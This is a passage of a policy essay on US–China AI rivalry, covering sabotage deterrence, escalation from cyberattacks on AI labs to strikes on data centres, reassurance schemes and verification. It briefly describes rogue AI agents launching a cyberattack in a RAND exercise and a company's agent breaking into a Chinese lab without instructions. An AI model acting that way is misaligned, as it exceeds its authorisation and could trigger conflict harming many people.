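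| | Follower waits | Follower sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| Leader races | 10, −20 | −10, −2 |

Suppose the follower can't see whether the leader is racing or holding back. The follower prefers to sabotage only if the leader is racing, and the leader prefers to race only if the follower won't sabotage it. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, because the other's best response would give it a reason to switch. In the only equilibrium, both act unpredictably. The leader races one time in ten and the follower sabotages two times in three, so nine out of ten acts of sabotage hit a leader that was holding back.

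If the follower can see whether the leader is racing, it sabotages the leader only for racing. The leader would lose 10 by racing and nothing by holding back, so it holds back, and no sabotage takes place. This assumes that sabotage works. If it stopped the leader less than half the time, the leader would race even though the follower could see it.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer the objection in these terms, but they argue that rivals would prefer mutual visibility to an all-out race, and that deterrence gives them a reason to accept inspections. The example supports them. When the follower has no visibility, the leader loses about 3.3 on average and the follower loses 2, while with full visibility neither loses anything. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly concludes that stability requires enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage on each side, and that states could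 increase both.

MAIM could have a stable equilibrium if inspections were good and sabotage was reliable, so the claim that it can never have one is too strong. At present, neither condition seems to hold. The side in the lead might also refuse inspections because it hoped to win outright. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that it would then hide the state of its programme, harden it and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear understandings between the two sides.

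In a September 2026 newspaper column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the wider AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. If Chicken is the better model, each government gains by convincing the other that it can't stop.

### Later changes and the response of governments

*Superintelligence Strategy* had presented MAIM as a deterrence regime resembling MAD, but by September 2025 the proposal had become more modest in some ways. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM only has to hold off dangerous projects "for some years", until states can move to something they can verify, and that it can be useful without preventing superintelligence. These claims make MAIM easier to defend, but they make it harder to say what would count as failure.

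Hendrycks and Khoja now describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In most cases, though, the sabotage would be preventive. They answer this objection by arguing that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself be considered an act of war, a view the UN Charter hardly supports.

The comparison with Iran also looks weaker now than when it was made, three months after the strikes of June 2025 and before the second war began. MAIM depends on watching a rival's programme, and the attacks made Iran's nuclear programme far harder to watch. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

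Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have adopted MAIM. Mazarr, writing after the reply to critics, found that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts did not see China approaching a point of decisive disadvantage. According to Kluth, President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests he is not preparing to accept a rival's veto. The Global Times editorial against strikes on Chinese data centres responded to a different American report and did not specify at what point China would sabotage American data centres.

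## How a limited attack could grow into a wider war

Washington or Beijing could attack the other's AI programme even if they never adopt MAIM. *Superpowers and AGI*, the August 2026 CNAS report that angered Global Times, sets out some ways the United States might do it. In the passages that TechRadar quotes, Jacob Stokes begins with sabotage, by agents on the spot or by hackers, and calls missiles and bombs "the final option". Headlines, including TechRadar's, nonetheless presented the report as a proposal to bomb China.

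According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, Stokes argues that governments already accept hacking, up to a point, as normal conduct short of war. Bombing would cross a threshold that China and the United States have not crossed. Even in the Korean War, when their armies were fighting each other, President Truman refused to let General MacArthur bomb bases in China.

Dir.bg also objects that the report does not consider how China would respond to being bombed. Stokes did warn of military escalation, as Global Times acknowledges, and he sensibly wants American agencies to work out beforehand what intelligence would justify an attack. But hacking is the milder choice only if the victim responds with restraint after finding the damage. One way to test whether it would is to follow an imagined case from start to finish.

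### A suspected breakthrough

Suppose that in 2028 American intelligence agencies hear that a Chinese company has automated most of its AI research. They have an informer in the company, a few intercepted messages and photographs of a new power line. Some officials think China will have AGI within weeks. Others think the company is exaggerating to win government money.

Participants in one of RAND's exercises on AGI wanted a quick way to tell whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, according to Predd and colleagues, but nobody has such a method.

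Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play governments and other actors in the AI race. The game's developers say governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The developers also say this worries them more than it used to. However, players can attack only because the designers made it a possible move.

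RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published in June 2026, suggests why sabotage might appeal to both governments. In its model, the two countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why: each country gains 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do, while a country that sabotages alone gains 4 and its victim gets nothing. Each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike to RAND's model makes the rivalry worse.

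The finding on repeated play is surprising, because repetition can make cooperation possible in textbook versions of this game. With the numbers above, two countries that would answer any sabotage with permanent sabotage of their own could avoid sabotage altogether if each valued next year's gains at least a third as much as this year's. But the threat of punishment next year does little to deter a government that expects one side to win the race permanently before then.

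The president could still stop here with very little harm, because the United States has done nothing that it would have to deny. Another month of spying might show that the informer was wrong, but a month seems like a long time to anyone who believes China needs only weeks.

### Sabotage that looks like preparation for war

The president approves a cyber operation to corrupt the company's training run and, if that fails, to damage the data centre's cooling. It seems the cautious choice because nobody is expected to die and the United States can deny involvement.

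American hackers can act in time in a crisis only if they have already broken into the rival's networks. A government that wants this option therefore has to break in years earlier, and the rival may find the intruders long before anyone has decided to use them.

In the imagined case, Chinese engineers find American malware in a substation that supplies both the data centre and an air base. The malware would look the same if the Americans had planned to black out the base on the first day of a war over Taiwan, and Chinese officers responsible for preparing for that war will probably conclude that this was the plan.

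Something like this has already happened with the roles reversed. In February 2024 American security agencies said that Chinese hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had got into American energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis or war. Washington issued public warnings and removed the hackers' malware from hundreds of privately owned routers, but did not use force. That restraint is encouraging, though Washington did not think at the time that a Chinese attack was days away.

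### Working out what happened

The Chinese company may not realise that anyone has attacked it. While training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the American company Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours. Most came from faulty equipment. Sabotage can go unnoticed among so many faults, but people who expect sabotage can also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

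Investigators might find a clue that is ten times as likely after sabotage as after an ordinary fault. If they had thought that 1 per cent of serious faults were sabotage, the clue raises the probability of sabotage to about 9 per cent. If a tense month had led them to put that share at 20 per cent, the same clue raises the probability to about 71 per cent. They could reason correctly in both cases and still give their leaders opposite advice.

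Leaders of the attacked country also have to find out who did it, and by 2028 the culprit might not be a government. Predd and colleagues describe another exercise in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. RAND ran it four times, with participants playing the president's senior advisers. A key need was to establish who was responsible, because that would shape how other countries responded.

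A smaller incident could be more dangerous in one way than an attack by AI agents on everyone, in which each government can see that the others are victims too. If an American company's agent broke into a single Chinese laboratory without instructions, investigators in Beijing would find American software, American servers and damage to America's main rival. Washington would truthfully deny responsibility, but its denial would sound the same as a lie. A permanent channel for reporting incidents might help if Washington used it before Beijing found the intrusion.

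Uncertainty about who attacked can also keep a conflict from growing, because it gives the victim's government an excuse to do nothing. Even a government that knows who attacked may keep quiet. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots in the Korean War. American leaders knew but said nothing publicly because they feared the public would demand a wider war.

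Private companies make it harder for governments to keep quiet about an attack. A security firm in Belarus, not the Iranian government, first reported the Stuxnet malware in 2010. If malware delayed a Chinese AI company's product launch, the company would be under pressure to explain the delay to its customers, and foreign researchers who found the malware would want to publish their findings.

### Retaliation in kind

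In the imagined case, Beijing concludes that Washington was responsible and retaliates by corrupting a training run at an American company. The company announces the break-in without knowing about the American operation that provoked it. The White House can't explain the provocation without admitting to that operation, so members of Congress see an unprovoked Chinese attack and call for a response.

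The historical record gives some reason to think that a limited attack would not grow into a wider war. After the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program, hackers whom American prosecutors later linked to Iran flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, and in 2012 malware wiped the data from about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Many analysts regard both as Iranian retaliation, but neither led to war.

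*Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, found that cyber operations between rival states seldom led to escalation. In war games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, players who suffered serious cyberattacks usually did not respond with force. Jacquelyn Schneider, who analysed those games, and Sarah Kreps later found in a survey that Americans were much less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a physical attack, even when they thought the two were about equally harmful.

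Leaders also have practical reasons for restraint. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan pointed out in 2019 that hackers often need months to get into a particular network, can't be sure what their attack will do, and rarely cause enough damage to change a rival's mind. A leader who wants to retaliate quickly may find that nobody has access to a suitable target.

This is good evidence that governments do not treat every hack as a reason for war. It is weaker evidence about an attack over an AI lead, because nearly all the victims in these studies could absorb the loss, and none thought the hackers had taken away its last chance to avoid domination. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argued in 2020 that hacking can relieve pressure while relations are fairly calm but make matters worse once both sides expect war. AI may also be making cyberattacks more destructive. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami,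 Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-enabled cyber operations rival physical weapons. If so, the public may not keep tolerating hacking.

Both governments could still stop now. Each has damaged the other's AI programme, each can believe it has responded, and nobody has died. An American president who could accept a slower race for both countries might even be content. The pressure to continue comes mainly from the fear of a Chinese lead in AI that prompted the first attack. If the Chinese company restores its model from a backup within two weeks, the United States will have revealed its malware and suffered retaliation for almost no gain.

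### Strikes on territory

American officials who still believe that AGI is close now propose bombing one or two buildings at night, when few people would be inside. They describe this as a small operation, but it might soon grow even if China did nothing.

A limited attack could grow partly because the country attacked can replace destroyed computing power with capacity from elsewhere in its territory. Suppose the project the United States fears uses a fifth of China's AI computing power, and the United States destroys half of the national total. The surviving half is still two and a half times what the project needs, so the Chinese government could keep the project running by taking computing power from other users. To keep it stopped, the United States would have to attack repeatedly or strike things that many data centres depend on, such as power lines and chip factories.

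A Chinese attack on the United States would have to be larger still. Segal's figures for 2025 suggest that China has 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power and the United States has 75 per cent. On those figures, China would have to destroy four-fifths of American capacity to draw level. 80,000 Hours gives a ratio of sixteen to one, which would mean destroying about 94 per cent.

China has far stronger air defences than Iran had, and many of its data centres are deep inland, so American commanders would also want to destroy radars and missile batteries along the route, and perhaps jam the networks that connect them. Chinese commanders would then start to lose their ability to detect incoming aircraft, and would not know that the Americans meant to hit only two buildings.

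Shared buildings add to the confusion. If the Chinese army rents space in a commercial data centre, a bomb meant for an AI model might also cut off a military headquarters. The United States has the same weakness. Defense.info calls mixing military and commercial work in one place a liability, and notes that the country's data centres are heavily concentrated a few miles from the Pentagon. Until its last seconds, a Chinese missile aimed at one of them would look much like one aimed at the American high command.

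Buried or dispersed data centres would provide some of the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller want, and a president who has to attack forty sites instead of four has a much stronger reason not to begin. But if deterrence fails, the attack will be roughly ten times as large, and some of the targets will need heavier bombs. Construction would also take years, and a rival that sees it start knows that it will soon be unable to attack, which makes preventive war tempting. Moving slowly would reduce this risk, and so would protecting the sites before anyone believes that AGI is close.

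### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

Iranian drones hit the Amazon data centres on 1 March 2026, one day into the war. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* identifies the drones as Shahed 136s, which are cheap and slow. The strikes started fires and cut power at the two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. In Bahrain, a drone hit near the third site, and it is unclear whether the site was the intended target.

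Cloud companies divide each region into zones so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. This protects well against accidents, which seldom happen in two places on the same day, but an enemy can deliberately hit several zones at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates.

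Kahn (2026) reported failures in banking and payment services. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* described the damage as moderate but the disruption as extensive. According to SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut, Iran did further damage in Bahrain in March and April, and Amazon expected full restoration to take months. TechRadar claims the strikes knocked American warfighting systems offline, but the American military has not said whether the strikes affected its operations.

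Moffet and Travers describe the bombing of data centres in Tehran on 5 March as a response to the attacks on Amazon. CSIS adds that another strike on 11 March hit a Tehran data centre linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. American and Israeli aircraft were already bombing the city, so they might have hit these buildings even without the attacks on Amazon. Still, The Intercept (2026) says nobody had deliberately attacked private data centres in a war before, and within two weeks data centres on both sides had come under attack.

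The Gulf strikes show that a few cheap drones can disrupt a region's computing for months, and that once a war is under way, restraint about attacking data centres can disappear within days. It is unclear from them whether such attacks would start a war between nuclear powers, because the war there had already begun, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the Amazon buildings stood in countries that had not joined the bombing of Iran.

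CSIS wants American policy to deter attacks on data as well as on people. A public promise to retaliate might protect some data centres, but it would make it harder for a president not to respond if one were attacked.

### Taiwan's chip factories

China might respond to American bombing by pressuring Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, including most of those that American AI companies use. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, expects that China would look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait, if technology controls cornered it. Bombing would put China under much more pressure than those controls.

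A blockade of Taiwan could hurt American AI as badly as missile strikes on its data centres would. Suppose American computing power doubles every year and all the new chips come from Taiwan. If deliveries stopped for a year, the United States would end it with half the computing power it would otherwise have had. Chip factories in Arizona would reduce the loss. The shortage would also build gradually, so a blockade would be little use to a government that expected to lose the AI race within weeks.

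China would suffer too, since its own industries depend on Taiwanese chips, and invading the island would not secure the supply. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and its Dutch supplier ASML could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded. In 2021 two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own factories as a deterrent. Chinese leaders could therefore deny the chips to the United States far more easily than keep them for themselves.

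Taiwan is also where a conflict between two countries would be most likely to draw in others. The United States would probably want to use its bases in Japan to break a blockade, and China could then attack those bases. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has spent decades preparing to fight over it, so once the fighting reached the strait, the original dispute over an AI company would no longer matter much, and a promise to leave data centres alone would not end the fighting.

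### Threats to nuclear forces

A limited attack could lead to nuclear war even if neither government intends one. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher, warned in 2018 that radars, satellites and communications often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker who destroys them to win a conventional battle may seem to be preparing a nuclear first strike. Some missiles, such as China's DF-26, can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and American pilots hunting for conventional missiles could destroy nuclear ones by mistake.

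An attack on AI data centres could land unusually close to nuclear weapons. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned dozens of data centres in the country's western deserts, many of them in Yiwu county in Xinjiang. Yiwu is part of Hami, where satellite photographs revealed a large field of missile silos in 2021. Chinese officers who saw American bombers heading for Hami would have little time to decide whether the target was the data centres or the silos. Because China has only about 600 warheads, far fewer than the United States, they might fear losing much of the force before it could be launched.

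Fear of a rival's lead in AI, the motive for the attack, also raises the risk of escalation. If Beijing thought American AI had begun to find its mobile launchers, it might disperse them, and American officials could read the dispersal as preparation to fire. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* recounts similar worries, including "flash wars" and planners who rely on recommendations from AI systems they cannot inspect.

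The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, held an exercise in October 2025 set three weeks into an imagined war over Taiwan in 2030. The foundation concluded that such a war would create strong pressure to use nuclear weapons in the region, especially on the American-led side, but that the United States and China could avoid a large-scale nuclear exchange. It also concluded that American reluctance to risk escalation led to defeat. This single exercise can't show how likely nuclear escalation is, because its designers set out to introduce it. The conclusion that the two countries could avoid a large-scale exchange deserves more caution than the one about pressure to use nuclear weapons, because real leaders would have to stop escalating after losing ships, bases or cities, with damaged communications and no organiser to tell them what the other side intended.

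Both governments have strong reasons to stop before that point. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, although American planners do not rely on the promise. More important, each government knows that the other could destroy its cities, a loss that no AI programme could justify.

The closest recent case to this situation is the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India fired missiles into Pakistan after a terrorist attack, and over four days the two nuclear powers struck each other's air bases. One of the bases India hit was near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military said that the body in charge of those weapons would meet, and the defence minister then said that no meeting was planned. The fighting stopped that day. Two nuclear powers can therefore bomb each other's territory and still stop, but in this case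 both governments could claim victory, and the balance of power had changed little. An American or Chinese leader who had started bombing to prevent a permanent loss of power would find it harder to stop while the rival's AI project was still running.

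## How a leading state could reassure its rival

A leading state might prevent an attack by persuading its rival that losing the race would not mean losing its independence. A promise alone may not be enough. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine had no way to enforce the promise, and the penalties other governments threatened did not stop Russia.

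A leading state's promise is easier to believe if breaking it would harm the leader more than it would help, and if the rival can see whether the leader is keeping it. It also helps if the leader could not reverse course quickly and if someone else controls the penalty for breaking the promise.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could make such a promise believable. By restraint they mean not threatening another country's survival, even if AI made that easy. The United States could still develop AI as fast as it liked, and might even gain a decisive strategic advantage, but it would not use that advantage to subjugate anyone.

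### Costs that reassure and costs that don't

AI makes the commitment problem worse in two ways. A penalty that looks heavy today might look trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. Its leaders may also be replaced, or may want more once they have more power.

Patell and Guest express the danger of a change in leadership as a formula. Suppose the rival would lose c from war now and V from being dominated later. Even if it trusts the present American government, it does better to attack if the chance of that government turning aggressive is greater than c/V. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it does better to attack when that chance is above 20 per cent.

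Expensive gestures of goodwill do not help much. Suppose that war would also cost the leader 20, and that an aggressive leader would gain 100 from dominating its rival while a restrained one would gain nothing. If a gesture costs 15 that can't be recovered, a restrained leader accepts the loss because war would cost more. An aggressive leader accepts it even more readily, since it expects to end up 85 ahead. If the gesture cost more than 20, the restrained leader would prefer to fight. An aggressive leader would therefore make any gesture that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from it.

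A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its word works better. If dominating the rival would bring a penalty of at least 100, even an aggressive government would gain nothing by it, so the rival doesn't have to work out which kind of government it faces. The penalty would also restrain a government that turned aggressive later, as long as the gains from domination had not grown.

Breaking a promise would damage a country's reputation, but that is probably too small a penalty to reassure a rival. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and foreign governments might no longer have the power to do so.

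### Measures open to Washington

Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, as an extension of American power. A promise from the US government would therefore have to reassure people who barely distinguish the government from American companies. Patell and Guest still focus on the government, because its armed forces would presumably carry out any domination of a rival.

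Diplomacy is the easiest place to start, but it proves little because a state can make reassuring statements whatever it intends. Regular talks would at least help Washington find out in time whether Beijing found its other measures credible. Those measures range from new instructions for AI models to weapons that nobody has yet built.

| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
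| Rules for AI models | Developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave | Models don't follow such documents reliably, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo the training |
| Limits built into chips | The hardware prevents AI systems from having the most threatening abilities | Seemingly harmless research could still lead to new weapons |
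| Stronger control by Congress | The president has to consult Congress before a first strike, including a covert one | A very fast attack might fall outside the law |
| Assets held abroad | A third party keeps something valuable, which the United States loses if it breaks its word | The United States might take it back by force |
| Weapons that can only defend | They fire only after an enemy attacks | The rest of the arsenal could still attack |
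| Automatic penalties | An American first strike triggers a switch that cuts power to important military data centres | An enemy could fake the signal |

Small details could make some of these reassurances ineffective. A 2014 Senate bill on war powers, which never became law, covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. It might not have covered an AI-enabled attack, which could take an hour and involve no soldiers.

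Weapons that fire only after an attack have to detect that attack, so each side would have a reason to fool them. In negotiations, each side would also favour a detection test that it secretly knew how to beat. The two sides might more easily agree on a missile that shuts down inside the rival's airspace, because the missile only has to determine its own location.

The closest precedent for an automatic penalty is the "snapback" clause that accompanied the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. European governments used the clause in 2025, but Iran, Russia and China refused to accept the result. Even an automatic penalty may need other governments to carry it out.

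### Chips held abroad

Assets held abroad come closest to meeting all the conditions for a believable promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, while American companies go on using them remotely. If the United States attacked its rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

The chips would be a better deposit than money because they could stay abroad indefinitely. The United States would want money back at some point and could wait until then to attack.

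In the earlier example, an aggressive American government would gain 100 from dominating China. If it lost chips abroad worth 40 by doing so, it would still come out 60 ahead, and China would have little reason to feel safe. If the chips were worth 100, it would gain nothing. But American forces might recapture the chips before the host could destroy them. If they had an even chance of doing so, the average loss would be only half the chips' value, so the chips would have to be worth 200 to cancel the gain.

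A deposit this large seems politically impossible. By Segal's figures, the United States would have to keep four-fifths of its AI computing power abroad for the loss of it to bring the country down to China's level. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree today to mechanisms that give up so much sovereignty. A smaller deposit could still be useful, because the United States would have to strike China and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking China alone.

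The host would also take a serious risk, because it would have to punish the strongest country in the world just after that country had attacked another. Beijing would have to trust the host to go through with this, and Washington would have to trust it not to act on a false alarm.

### When the rival is unsure

Patell and Guest think reassuring China would be difficult, and might require technical breakthroughs, if China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. They are more hopeful if China is unsure.

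Suppose again that China attacks if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 20 per cent. If it is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, Washington has to persuade it that the chance of the United States using that advantage is no more than 20 per cent. Suppose instead that China sees a 70 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington will then use it. The overall chance of domination is about 25 per cent. To bring it below 20 per cent, Washington only has to lower China's estimate of the chance that it will use the advantage from 50 to 40 per cent.

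This makes modest measures worth trying, since Beijing's public statements suggest that it is far from sure. But some could backfire. If the Pentagon announced special oversight for secret AI weapons, Chinese analysts might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

Patell and Guest discuss only American promises. If China were in the lead, some of the measures would be harder for it to use, because it has no independent legislature or press to hold its leaders to their word. Deposits and inspections depend less on domestic politics, but China is short of advanced chips, so depositing them would be a greater sacrifice.

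### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

Under Mazarr's proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. The state that is behind would therefore have to reassure the leader too. The two governments could also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

He accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI programmes and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make itself harder to hurt by dispersing and protecting data centres and preparing the whole country for cyberattacks and other disasters. It would keep the ability to retaliate, so that nobody could expect to get away with an attack.

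The proposal reflects Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. No single moment would then give one country control over the rest. He expects a growing number of separate dangers, such as AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, that bombing a rival's data centres would do nothing to stop. If progress were sudden, the promises he proposes would be much harder to sustain.

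Frelinger and Mueller also want to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt. Their AGI Rideout strategy would add ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. It is not meant to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's plan would not slow AI either, so the two proposals differ more in how much they depend on reassurance than in the pace of development.

AGI Rideout has the considerable advantage of not needing China's cooperation. A country that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack, so the strategy could make Washington calmer if it fell behind. It is less clear that it would calm Beijing, because American defences against new Chinese weapons might look like an attempt to neutralise China's deterrent. Missile defences caused this sort of worry during the Cold War, and in 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit them. Promises like Mazarr's could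 therefore be a useful addition to AGI Rideout.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement to limit AI development would need verification. Chips are the easiest part to check. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could track them from the factory to the data centre. Large data centres are also easy to find, but inspectors would need other ways to tell whether the work done in them was permitted.

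Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that countries could account for how they use their computing power. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so a government could show what most of its chips were doing and leave only a little "dark compute" unexplained. Even a small unexplained share might be too much. If a government with a million chips left 1 per cent of a year's computing unexplained, it could secretly run 20,000 chips for six months.

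Counting chips is not enough to check a particular training run. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run to see whether the record matched the snapshots.

Inspectors might also want to confirm that a finished model lacked some dangerous ability. They would then have to make sure that nobody changed the model afterwards and that no stronger model existed in secret. Patell and Guest consider such claims extremely difficult to verify.

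Most of the technology for verification is at an early stage, apart from satellite photographs, chip sales records and tests of published models. In 2025, researchers working on chips that could enforce limits on their own use thought the chips might take several years to develop. Brundage points out that earlier arms control agreements also needed years of research and negotiation, which is a good reason to start work before anyone urgently needs an agreement.

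### Why inspections may expose secrets

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same from outside, so inspectors would have to examine code, data and methods to tell them apart, which could expose a country's military capabilities and its companies' trade secrets. Nuclear inspections are easier to accept because nuclear plants are largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector at a reactor learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

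This is a strong objection to inspecting models. It is weaker against counting chips or checking how much computing each site does, which would reveal less. But Tehran's complaint that inspections help an attacker would still apply.

Vaynman and Volpe want the leading powers to keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI, rather than limit AI itself. They could, for example, run military AI on isolated networks or special chips. Governments have created this kind of separation before. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos and the space rockets were still above ground, which made them easy to tell apart.

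Vaynman and Volpe concede that their plan would work only if cheating brought a small, short-lived advantage and if reaching AGI first did not allow a state to eliminate its rivals. The plan is therefore least useful if the first state to reach AGI could eliminate its rivals, which is the case governments fear most.

### How verification changes the incentive to race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between developing AGI carefully and speeding up at the expense of safety. The winner gains A and the loser gains B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one speeds up, the careful country's chance drops to x. If either speeds up, both suffer an expected harm of c from accidents, misuse or conflict.

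Against a careful rival, speeding up is worthwhile if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.25, so the left side is 20. If the expected harm is 30, a country facing a careful rival gets 60 by being careful and 50 by racing. If the rival is racing, the country gets 10 by being careful and 30 by racing. It should therefore be careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival is being careful too. Inspections could provide that confidence, which would be reason enough for both countries to stop racing.

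If the expected harm is only 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Knowing that the rival is careful doesn't remove the incentive to race, because a country then gets 70 by racing instead of 60 by not racing.

Verification can still help if the countries choose repeatedly, because each can threaten to race as soon as it catches the other cheating. As an example, assume that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each month and that any benefits before then are ignored. A country that cheats gets 70 if AGI arrives before its rival finds out. If the rival finds out first, both race and each gets 50. Keeping the agreement gives each country 60, so cheating is better only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the rival finds out. That takes seven months of undetected cheating,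 so inspectors who reliably found violations within six months would remove the incentive to cheat. If AGI had more than an even chance of arriving each month, a one-month delay in detection would be too long.

The model assumes that both countries judge the risks in the same way. Abraham and colleagues note that they may not, which matters because a government that thinks AGI is safe has little reason to hold back. The model also leaves out sabotage, which was each country's best choice in RAND's later model. A country that feared sabotage might refuse the inspections that would make restraint possible.

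### What restraint could cost the leader

Patell and Guest argue that the United States would protect itself by reassuring its rival, because a preventive war would do the country extreme damage even if it won. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war. Many Americans would see reassurance as a concession that could lose their country its lead, but the restraint Patell and Guest propose requires it to give up only domination.

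This is a good answer for promises about the use of force. It is less convincing for limits on what AI models can do, because a model that can't help design weapons may also be unable to help with much ordinary science. Rivals might also demand more promises once they saw that Washington could bind itself. Patell and Guest want to confine such promises to reasonable demands, like respect for sovereignty, but leave open how.

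Promises may not outlast the government that makes them. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal President Obama had made with Iran. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. Laws are harder to reverse than a president's statements, and chips under another country's control would be harder still to bring home. The promise also need not last for ever, since China would have to trust the United States for only two years if it expected to catch up by then.

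A leader could also share some of the benefits of its AI. Brundage, writing for Kreps and colleagues, suggests rewarding countries that follow safety rules by giving them early access to commercial products and some knowledge of new AI capabilities. Giving a rival the weights of an advanced model would be a stronger gesture, but the rival, or anyone who stole a copy, could remove the safeguards and use the model to launch cyberattacks or design a pathogen.

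The leader could avoid this by letting its rival use the model only on the leader's own servers, where it could block dangerous requests. This would be safer but much less reassuring, because the leader could also cut off the rival's access at any time. Sharing what AI produces, such as new medicines, would be less risky, though it would do little to calm a government worried about its missile submarines.

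## What direct talks between Washington and Beijing cover

The United States and China would have to negotiate most of these measures directly, but they have only recently begun to talk about AI. They held one formal meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and another in the United States in September 2026. A third was due that November.

### From Woodside to Lima

In November 2023, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed to open a dialogue on AI and restore high-level military communications. According to NDTV's *Biden Calls Xi "Dictator" After Meeting To Strike Deals On Fentanyl, AI*, the agreements largely reversed steps China had taken after then-House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

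The two governments held the dialogue once under Biden. On 14 May 2024, officials from the White House and the State Department met for a day in Geneva with a delegation from several Chinese ministries. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

Six months later, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment in nearly the same words, which is unusual. But they offered no way to verify compliance, and the commitment covers only the final decision. An AI system that wrongly reported incoming missiles could still mislead the person making that decision.

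### The summits of 2026

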